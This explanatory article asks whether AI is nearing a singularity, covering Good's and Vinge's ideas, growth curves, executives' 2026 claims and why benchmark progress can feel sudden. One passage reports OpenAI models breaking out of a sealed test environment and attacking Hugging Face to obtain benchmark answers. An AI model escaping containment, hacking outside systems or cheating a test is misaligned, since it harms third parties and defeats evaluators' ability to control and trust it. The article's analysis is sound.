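# Is AI progress approaching a singularity? How forecasters tell a fast year from a take-off

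## What did Vinge mean by a singularity, and what would a take-off look like?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which people create an intelligence greater than their own, that intelligence takes over the work of invention, and humans can no longer forecast what comes next. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, named it in the early 1980s. A take-off is a period that might lead to a singularity, in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) keeps accelerating because AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. Writers also use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, but they differ on how much human help the term allows.

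The AI systems at issue today are language models. Companies train these programs on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, then train them further to answer questions, write code and operate other software. Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A company releases a model when it first lets outsiders use it. These models have improved so quickly that in July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had begun. Whether he was right depends partly on what "singularity" means.

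### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The core argument is older than the term "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than its makers could. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build it before the twentieth century ended, and he opened the paper by claiming that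 human survival depended on building it early.

The date was wrong, and the argument has a gap. Good's premises imply that the machine can design a better one, but not how long that would take. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a machine twice as able as its makers may still need longer to produce its successor than they needed to produce it. Progress would then slow down and might stop. Harris, in a summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes the stronger version that most people have in mind, in which each round of self-improvement leaves the system better equipped for the next, and the rounds may repeat many times, perhaps very rapidly. Whether ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements is an empirical question that economists can put into equations.

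### Vinge's singularity

In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. In that piece, he predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He also complained that a science-fiction writer who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

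The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, it means a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results, as the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry explains. In physics, it means the centre of a black hole, where the laws of science and the ability to predict break down, according to a line by Stephen Hawking which the Long Now Foundation quotes. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described a singularity as a place where some regularity disappears and the rules change profoundly, but "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Many popular accounts, however, take the infinity literally.

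His fullest statement is a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
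- links between people and computers so close that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

All but the biological route depended on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his dates on that trend. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", or by 2023. He was more careful in the body of the essay. He admitted that enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so he specified that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That range had not yet ended in 2026.

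Vinge thought that the routes through networks and human-computer links, which he called intelligence amplification, were probably easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. A programmer who works with a language model today is arguably closer to intelligence amplification than to building a mind from scratch. Much of the current disagreement over how much human help recursive self-improvement allows is about where one route ends and the other begins.

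Vinge's mechanism is the same as Good's, with a claim about speed added. He argued that progress will be much faster when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and he saw no reason why that progress should not include creating still more intelligent entities in even less time. He compared this to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would make the new era as different from human history as humans are from other animals.

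Vinge thought forecasts would fail partly because of the speed of change and partly because of who would be doing the inventing. In the 2001 interview, he said that once the creative impetus no longer came from humans, the result would be in some sense unknowable to them. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought he had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence, without which the world would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. By that standard, even a spectacular decade of human-led research would not be a singularity. Elon University quotes him describing his vision as "very narrow": if people ever make a machine as smart as a human, a machine smarter than any human is only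 a small leap further.

### What he expected to see on the way

Vinge listed symptoms that should appear as the singularity came closer:

- Other creative fields would run into the science-fiction writer's difficulty. Comic-book writers already worried about how to draw something spectacular once ordinary technology could produce every visible effect.
- Automation would replace higher and higher levels of work. Truly productive work would fall to a smaller and smaller elite, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true.
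- Ideas would spread faster, and the most radical would quickly become commonplace. When he began writing, he thought, an idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 it took about eighteen months. He allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.
- The notion of the singularity itself would loom larger over human affairs until everybody took it for granted.

The singularity would probably arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution. The event that triggered it might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would have thought they were only adjusting some parameters.

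The list is a weak test. Its only quantity is the eighteen months, and every symptom on it could also follow from rapid progress that humans make with better tools. Checking whether the symptoms are present requires data on jobs and on the spread of the technology. The list also assumes that there will be time to look for symptoms, which is not certain on Vinge's own account. In the 2005 talk he distinguished a soft take-off, in which the transition takes years and people may dispute when it began and ended, from a hard take-off, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. He was hopeful about the soft kind. He compared the hard kind to an avalanche or an earthquake, probably beyond any rational planning. The term has since been used more loosely. Fortune (2025) defined "takeoff" as the moment AI begins to self-improve, whereas Vinge described a transition that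 takes place over a period of time.

Vinge also described how a singularity might fail to happen. In 1993 he wrote that if the doubters were right, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. In 2005 he offered a mock law under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware performance, so each tenfold gain in computing power yields the same small improvement.

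Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, turned this into a scenario called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Nobody works out how to write the software for a thinking machine, and by 2040 ageing enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking what happened to the singularity. Projects that try to exploit more powerful computers fail more and more spectacularly, some so badly that no amount of money can disguise it, and large attempts at total automation end in disasters. Customers stop wanting hardware they cannot use, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law, the long-running trend of exponential improvement in chips, ends before reaching any physical limit.

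For the time after that period, he sketched three long futures: a return to nuclear standoff, a stable golden age, and a cycle of collapses and recoveries, which he found much more plausible than the golden age. He presented all this as contingency planning and still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. In the Age of Failed Dreams, demand for computing dries up. That had not happened by July 2026, when ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described a stock market and an economy that relied increasingly on massive AI spending. This counts against the scenario for now, although investors can also spend heavily on projects that later fail.

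### Fast, accelerating, or feeding on itself

People now use "singularity" for at least three different claims about progress.

One meaning of "singularity" is simply that progress is fast. A 1989 story by M. Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, described the singularity as a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. Progress at a constant speed would fit that description if it were fast enough.

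Another is that progress is accelerating, meaning that its rate is rising. Von Neumann's remark is an example. Acceleration can have ordinary causes, such as companies hiring more researchers or buying more computers every year.

Good and Vinge claimed that progress feeds on itself because its products take over the work of making more progress. This is the only one of the three claims that describes a mechanism, and it does not guarantee acceleration. If research problems get harder as quickly as AI gets better at solving them, the trend line may stay straight even when AI does most of the work of building AI.

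Suppose some measure of AI ability is 1 in year 0 and 2 in year 5. At least three curves fit those two points.

| Year | Linear: adds 0.2 a year | Exponential: doubles every 5 years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 9.375 | 2.88 | 3.67 | 16 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | infinite |
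| 20 | 5 | 16 | no value |

An exponential curve eventually passes any number, but it is finite on every date. Each doubling takes the same five years, so a hundred doublings take 500 years. On the hyperbola, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on. These times never add up to more than 10 years, so an endless series of doublings fits inside a decade. The exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year, while the hyperbola's growth rate rises with its level, from 10 percent a year when the measure is at 1 to 20 percent at 2 and 40 percent at 4.

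No real quantity becomes infinite. Before year 10 the researchers would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments, and growth would slow. The formula must stop describing the world by the date at which it predicts infinity, which is close to what Vinge meant by the loss of a regularity. He wrote loosely of an "exponential runaway", but a process in which each generation arrives sooner than the last, and improves on it by a similar factor, belongs in the right-hand column.

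The table also shows why "accelerating" needs a stated scale. The exponential curve's yearly increase keeps growing in absolute terms but stays constant as a percentage, so two people can look at the same curve and reasonably disagree about whether progress is speeding up. The curves also separate late. At year 7.5 the linear and exponential values differ by only about 13 percent, which a moderately noisy measurement would hide.

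A singularity in Vinge's sense could happen without hyperbolic growth. Machines could pass human ability on a steady exponential trend, with human researchers doing the research until that point. Any take-off would then come after the singularity.

### What the technology leaders said in 2026

Shivam's *AI singularity explained* collected the statements of four company heads at the end of July 2026, and the statements are about different things.

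Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI developers use, said on Lex Fridman's podcast on 23 March that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans in all areas, had effectively arrived. His claim is about the level AI has reached and doesn't predict how that level will change. Shivam counts him among those using the word "singularity", but The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Huang dismissed talk of a singularity, and of AI gaining consciousness, as speculative and "made up". He can say AGI has arrived and still dismiss talk of a singularity because most writers treat AGI as a milestone that might precede one.

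Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on 20 May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". He described the progress of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal. On that view, the singularity is near but has not begun.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had declared something similar in January, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, and on 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that he pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. These striking abilities are evidence that AI progress is fast, but they don't directly show whether it is speeding up further progress.

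Altman said on the Relentless podcast on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Four days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a hacking benchmark. ABC News took Altman to mean that AI had crossed the threshold of improving itself. He was more guarded in his June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", which described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said this was different from an AI system rewriting its own code without human help. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this gradual change with the unmistakable break that the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted. The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because Vinge had classed Kurzweil's view as a soft take-off. Altman's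 version is in effect a soft take-off, and its starting date is disputable, as Vinge expected of soft take-offs. It is also hard to refute because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, people could take each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

Most of the researchers who replied rejected the claim, several in comments to Business Insider that Shivam reports. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it, since Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. If humans still do most of the research, the loop that Good described has not closed. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville made the same distinction, saying that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

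Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on advanced AI, was less dismissive. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, held back because current systems do not keep learning from experience. The Week quotes him comparing them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) raised a similar objection, that AI could not yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Bostrom also pointed out that someone falling into a black hole notices nothing special when crossing the point of no return. If he is right, we cannot judge Altman's claim by whether daily life seems normal or feels momentous.

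Good's machine needs only the skill to design a better machine, and he hoped that it would be docile. Neither he nor Vinge required AI to have desires or goals of its own, but two other objections treat these as necessary. The economist Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto argued that AI systems "do not want anything". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would include AI setting its own goals, which the models that attacked Hugging Face had not done. Jackson made a stronger objection when he noted that OpenAI could still shut the models down, because Vinge did describe the runaway as beyond any hope of control. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus added that people could switch these systems off whenever they chose, and that none of the executives had defined the term.

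James Barrat, an author who has warned about AI for years, was the only commentator in Shivam's account who agreed with Altman. He cited the Hugging Face attack as proof that AI had already "slipped from our control". In the same month, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a statement about the feedback loop, asking governments to prepare ways to slow the most advanced AI development, for use if automated AI research begins to compound faster than institutions can follow.

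## Why can steady progress feel sudden to the people who use the models?

Most people judge the speed of AI progress from the models they use. The progress they notice depends on which jobs a model can finish, when its maker releases it, what it costs and what software runs it. Any of these can change abruptly while the models' ability rises steadily, and any of them can hide an improvement.

Checking an impression of sudden progress requires a measure of the trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI frontier, which is the best score any released model has reached by a given date, has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half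 the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

### The usefulness threshold

Suppose a job has 20 steps and a mistake at any step ruins the result. A model that errs on 10 percent of steps finishes the job with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. In general, a model with error rate *e* finishes *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so the longest job it finishes half the time has about 0.69/*e* steps. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles that length.

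Whether the model is useful also depends on how much time people lose when it fails. Suppose a person needs an hour to do the job by hand and half an hour to check the model's work, and redoes the whole job whenever the model fails.

| Errors per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Steps finished half the time | Average time the person spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 6.6 | 83 minutes |
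| 5% | 36% | 13.5 | 68 minutes |
| 2.5% | 60% | 27.4 | 54 minutes |
| 1.25% | 78% | 55.1 | 43 minutes |

The error rate halves from each row to the next. At 5 percent, the model still wastes its user's time, and at 2.5 percent it saves six minutes per job. Someone who gave up on the model at 5 percent and came back at 2.5 percent could reasonably say it had suddenly started to work. The next halving after the table, to 0.625 percent, raises the chance of finishing only from 78 to 88 percent, so progress on this job would then seem to slow down even though the trend in the error rate hadn't changed.

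The threshold also depends on how long checking takes. If checking takes 15 minutes instead of 30, delegating starts to save time once the model succeeds a quarter of the time, and the user reaches the threshold one row earlier. Programmers often have automated tests that check their code quickly, which is one reason they might notice a leap before lawyers or managers do.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how accurate each step must be for the length of job a model finishes half the time to double every period. After *t* periods, the required accuracy is 2 to the power −1/2ᵗ, which gives 50, 71, 84, 92, 96 and 98 percent for jobs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. The gain in accuracy shrinks from 21 points to 2 while job length keeps doubling. Scores on a benchmark of short questions can therefore seem to level off while the model becomes able to finish much longer jobs.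 The paper calls this growth hyperbolic, which describes how job length rises with accuracy, not with time. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, job length doubles at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Real models don't follow the formula exactly. It assumes that every step carries the same independent risk of error, but in the paper's own experiments accuracy changed over the course of a long job, and models could sometimes correct their mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently over repeated attempts, and that across models reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. A user who cannot tell which runs will fail has to check all of them, so agents may become useful later than their average accuracy would suggest.

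Progress may also show up later at work than on a test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out that METR's original tasks were tidy, isolated projects with clear success criteria. METR rated the more complex ones for "messiness" on a 16-point scale, and they averaged 3.2, compared with 9 to 15 for writing a good research paper.

### Release dates and names

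Users see progress only when a company releases something. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, topped the ECI for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader led for about seven weeks.

At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress adds about two ECI points. That is less than the uncertainty in a typical score. Epoch's 90 percent interval for GPT-5 Pro, for example, runs from 148.9 to 152.5. A user who tries every new leader will struggle to see any difference, while one who upgrades once a year gets all 14 points at once.

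Model names also shape expectations. Understanding AI argued that disappointment with GPT-5 was inevitable because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been so consequential. The whole number led people to expect another such step, and many associated it with a much larger training run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute (the total computation in the final training run) than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted its focus to the later stages of training.

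OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to earlier models. In December 2024 it announced its second generation of reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before answering. These models raised the best scores on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science benchmarks by more than ten percentage points. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* suggests that they would probably have seemed worthier of the name. The scores would have been the same, but the public would have dated the leap to a different month.

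### Models that outsiders cannot use yet

Companies finish models before they release them, so the public frontier lags behind the internal frontier, which includes unreleased models. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, it already had a far more capable model, as Obsolete notes, and ChatGPT itself ran on technology nearly a year old. GPT-4 came out a few months later, so users saw two leaps in quick succession, although almost three years separated GPT-4 from GPT-3.

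A change in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it changes how fast progress appears to be, whereas a constant delay only shifts the curve to a later date. Suppose the internal frontier rises by 14 points a year, and over one year companies cut the delay from six months to zero. The public frontier then covers 18 months of progress in 12 and rises by 21 points. If the delay instead grows from zero to six months, the public frontier rises by only 7 points. An outsider who looks only at released models cannot tell these cases from a real change of pace, which is one reason Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models are useful.

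The gap between what AI can do and what users see might be widest early in a take-off, when it matters most. Obsolete argues that a company whose AI could automate AI research would have a strong incentive to keep this secret and use the AI for its own work. Users might then notice nothing unusual.

### Price and access

Most people may not use a new kind of model even after it is released. Reasoning models had been on the market for eleven months when GPT-5 launched. Just after the launch, Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who quoted the figures on his blog, remarked on how few people had ever used the menu to switch away from the default model, GPT-4o.

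The release of GPT-5 therefore brought some users a much bigger improvement than others. In Epoch AI's table, the last version of GPT-4o scores 129.4, the reasoning model o3 scores 147.1 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Someone who had been using o3 gained about 3 points. A free user who went from GPT-4o to GPT-5's reasoning mode could have gained about 21, more than a year's progress at the recent rate. The typical free user's gain was smaller, because most free users' questions still went to the faster mode, which doesn't reason and was a much smaller improvement.

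Falling prices can also make steady progress feel sudden. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. An agent may need to call a model hundreds of times to complete one job, so a business might find a capable agent too expensive one month and worth buying the next.

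### The software around the model

A harness is a program that connects a model to its task. It gives the model the task, carries out the actions the model chooses and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. A better harness can raise a score without any change to the model.

ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually clear example. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

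ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. On this harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward and can't otherwise see its earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories instead of losing them. The gap between the two headline scores comes from the harness, although their effort settings also differ. At the same "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8 percent on the Standard harness and 99.9 percent on the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 percent on the adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

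OpenAI had described the cause five weeks earlier, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the explanation.

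Many reports, including TNW's own, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent, so the difference in harness explains only part of the apparent leap. A rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent is still enormous for two models released two months apart, and ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". It is hard to say how much of that rise is a threshold effect, because a model usually goes from failing a game to finishing it once it understands the rules.

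### GPT-5 in August 2025

In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Within days, users were posting GPT-5's simple mistakes in mathematics and geography, as Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported. They also complained that OpenAI had taken away the older models they liked. The AI critic Gary Marcus declared, "My work here is truly done," and newspapers and magazines asked whether AI progress was hitting a wall.

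GPT-5 was an ordinary step by Epoch's measure. Its ECI score was 150.00, and Epoch's trend line is at 150.07 for its release date. Epoch fitted that line later and included GPT-5 among its 13 points, but leaving GPT-5 out would barely have moved the line at that date. Results on individual tests were mixed. Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that the model's gain on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was in line with the trend, while on the earlier ARC-AGI tests the model failed to beat its rival Grok 4.

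Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 is the fairest test of whether progress slowed between the numbered releases. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and that GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. OpenAI took 34 months to make the first leap and 29 months to make the second, so the horizon doubled slightly faster the second time, about every 6.2 months rather than about every 6.6.

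Release timing explains most of the gap between GPT-5's measured progress and people's disappointment with it. People compared GPT-5 with models that were a few weeks or months old, and the previous leader on the ECI, o3-pro, was only 2.5 points behind. Epoch's year-end review likewise attributes the disappointment to more frequent releases rather than a slowdown. The name "GPT-5" added to the disappointment because it led people to expect a larger improvement.

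GPT-5 used a router, a program that decided which of several models should answer each question. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted, Altman admitted that the router had been down for part of the launch period, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Even in normal use, the improvement was easy to miss. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger thezvi rated the reasoning versions as substantial upgrades but found the standard version not noticeably more intelligent than GPT-4o for typical use.

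The disappointment had some basis, however, because a model that landed on the trend was evidence against the faster progress some people had expected in 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that unusually fast progress that year had seemed quite plausible, and pushes back its estimate of when AI would automate AI research. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* called the model a solid step on the trend line that made an exponential take-off harder to argue for. Those readings have held up better than claims that progress had hit a wall, since the ECI frontier stood at 162.5 by June 2026, still close to the trend line.

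### Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

A few months after the GPT-5 launch, many programmers had the opposite experience. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, within a week of new models from OpenAI and Google. Willison (2025) reviewed it that day in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, a title that doesn't suggest a breakthrough. Six weeks later, Willison (2026) wrote that November felt like an inflection point, when incremental improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and models can suddenly solve much harder coding problems.

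The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, quoted by LeadDev, agreed, calling the releases of November and December the tipping point at which AI "got really good at generating code". *November Inflection* (2026) describes a developer who, after almost four decades of programming, wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 without realising they were his last.

The ECI shows no corresponding leap. Opus 4.5 scored 149.97, no higher than GPT-5 had scored in August and about four points below the trend line for its date. GPT-5.1, from the same month, scored 149.63. The frontier stayed close to the trend, with GPT-5.2 Pro reaching 155.07 on 11 December, when the trend line was at 154.96.

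An index that averages over many subjects could miss a leap in programming alone, so the time horizon, which METR measures mostly on software tasks, is a better check. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) found that the new models continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024. They also admitted that agentic coding had improved faster over the previous three to five months than they had expected, and they shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Part of that revision came from METR's new set of tasks and from re-examining older data, so it doesn't imply that the trend itself sped up in November.

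A threshold fits these facts well. If the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, it grows about 1.8-fold between the releases of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. In the 20-step example, this corresponds to nearly halving the error rate, which is enough to take a model from finishing about a third of the jobs to finishing more than half. A threshold would also explain the six-week delay, since programmers had to give the agents longer jobs before they could discover that the agents now finished them.

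Other factors probably made the change more noticeable. *November Inflection* credits Opus 4.5 together with Claude Code, the harness that lets Anthropic's models read and edit files and run programs. But Claude Code had been available for about half a year by then, so the harness alone cannot explain the timing. Opus 4.5 was also much cheaper than the previous Opus, at $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output (a token is a word or part of one).

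The evidence about users is weaker than the evidence about scores because it comes largely from enthusiasts, who can be wrong about which change they felt. Willison's January post and *November Inflection* both place GPT-5.2 in November, although OpenAI released it in December, and Willison's later page on the inflection names GPT-5.1 instead. An earlier METR experiment, which Obsolete mentions, suggested that AI tools could slow programmers down while making them feel faster. Still, people were paying for the agents. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion by early February. Something useful had changed, but we can't tell from users' accounts whether programming ability also rose faster than its trend.

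### Why a threshold still matters

A leap in usefulness is real for anyone whose work it changes, even when the underlying trend is as steady as the straight ECI line. A company that can now delegate a job it couldn't delegate last year may hire fewer people or attempt projects it would have ruled out. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions. OpenAI's work on models that could follow them led to ChatGPT and brought the technology to the general public.

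A sudden leap at a threshold doesn't justify extrapolating from it. The jump from 36 to 60 percent in the 20-step example gives no reason to expect the next improvement sooner, because the error rate is still halving at the same pace. Progress is accelerating only if the error rate starts to halve faster.

Forecasters use smooth trends to predict abrupt events. Kokotajlo and colleagues define an "Automated Coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They estimate its date partly by extending the time-horizon trend to a required length, which Kokotajlo put at one year of human work at an 80 percent success rate. A company could reach that point without any break in the curve. AI would then take over work that includes building better AI, which could change the trend itself.

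## What do the capability scales measure, and can speed be read from them?

Whether AI progress looks steady or accelerating depends partly on the scale. The two scales forecasters use most, the ECI and METR's time horizon, both start from a record of how well each model did on each test. Turning that record into a trend requires an estimate of how much harder one test is than another. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR times people doing the tasks.

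### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one, and strong models all score near 100 percent on an easy one, so it can't show a trend over many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI uses their method for the ECI. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

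score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The formula comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. They use it to calculate the chance that a person answers a question correctly, but here it gives a model's average score on a whole benchmark. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If the slope is 1, a model scores 73 percent when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88 percent at two units and 95 percent at three.

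Models that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks. Suppose model X scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark and model Y scores 88 percent, so Y is two units above X in ability. On a harder benchmark, Y scores 27 percent and model Z scores 73 percent, so Z is two units above Y. Z must then be four units above X, although X and Z never took the same test. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these are poorly linked to the rest.

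The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. The researchers therefore fixed one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1, which puts GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. Epoch AI stretches the published version so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains in describing a similar index. One original unit is then worth roughly 24 ECI points. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 165 does not mean that a model is 10 percent better than one at 150, just as 22°C is not 10 percent hotter than 20°C.

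Scores shift when Epoch AI refits the index, even for models that nobody has retested. In the example above, if new results show that the harder benchmark has a slope of 2 instead of 1, Z's lead over Y falls from two units to one. New benchmarks cause the most trouble because almost every model scores near zero on them at first, and in that range large differences in ability barely change the score. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The method also counts each benchmark as one item, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

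A single number also leaves out differences in what models are good at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, than its overall ability predicted. Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's scale begins with people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks from three collections:

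- 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script;
- 97 tasks from a collection named HCAST, which take between a minute and 30 hours, such as finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes);
- 7 machine-learning research tasks, each set at eight hours.

METR then timed professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that 140 people made 563 attempts at tasks in the full HCAST collection, with the same instructions and computer environment as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, METR had no suitable human times and used researchers' estimates.

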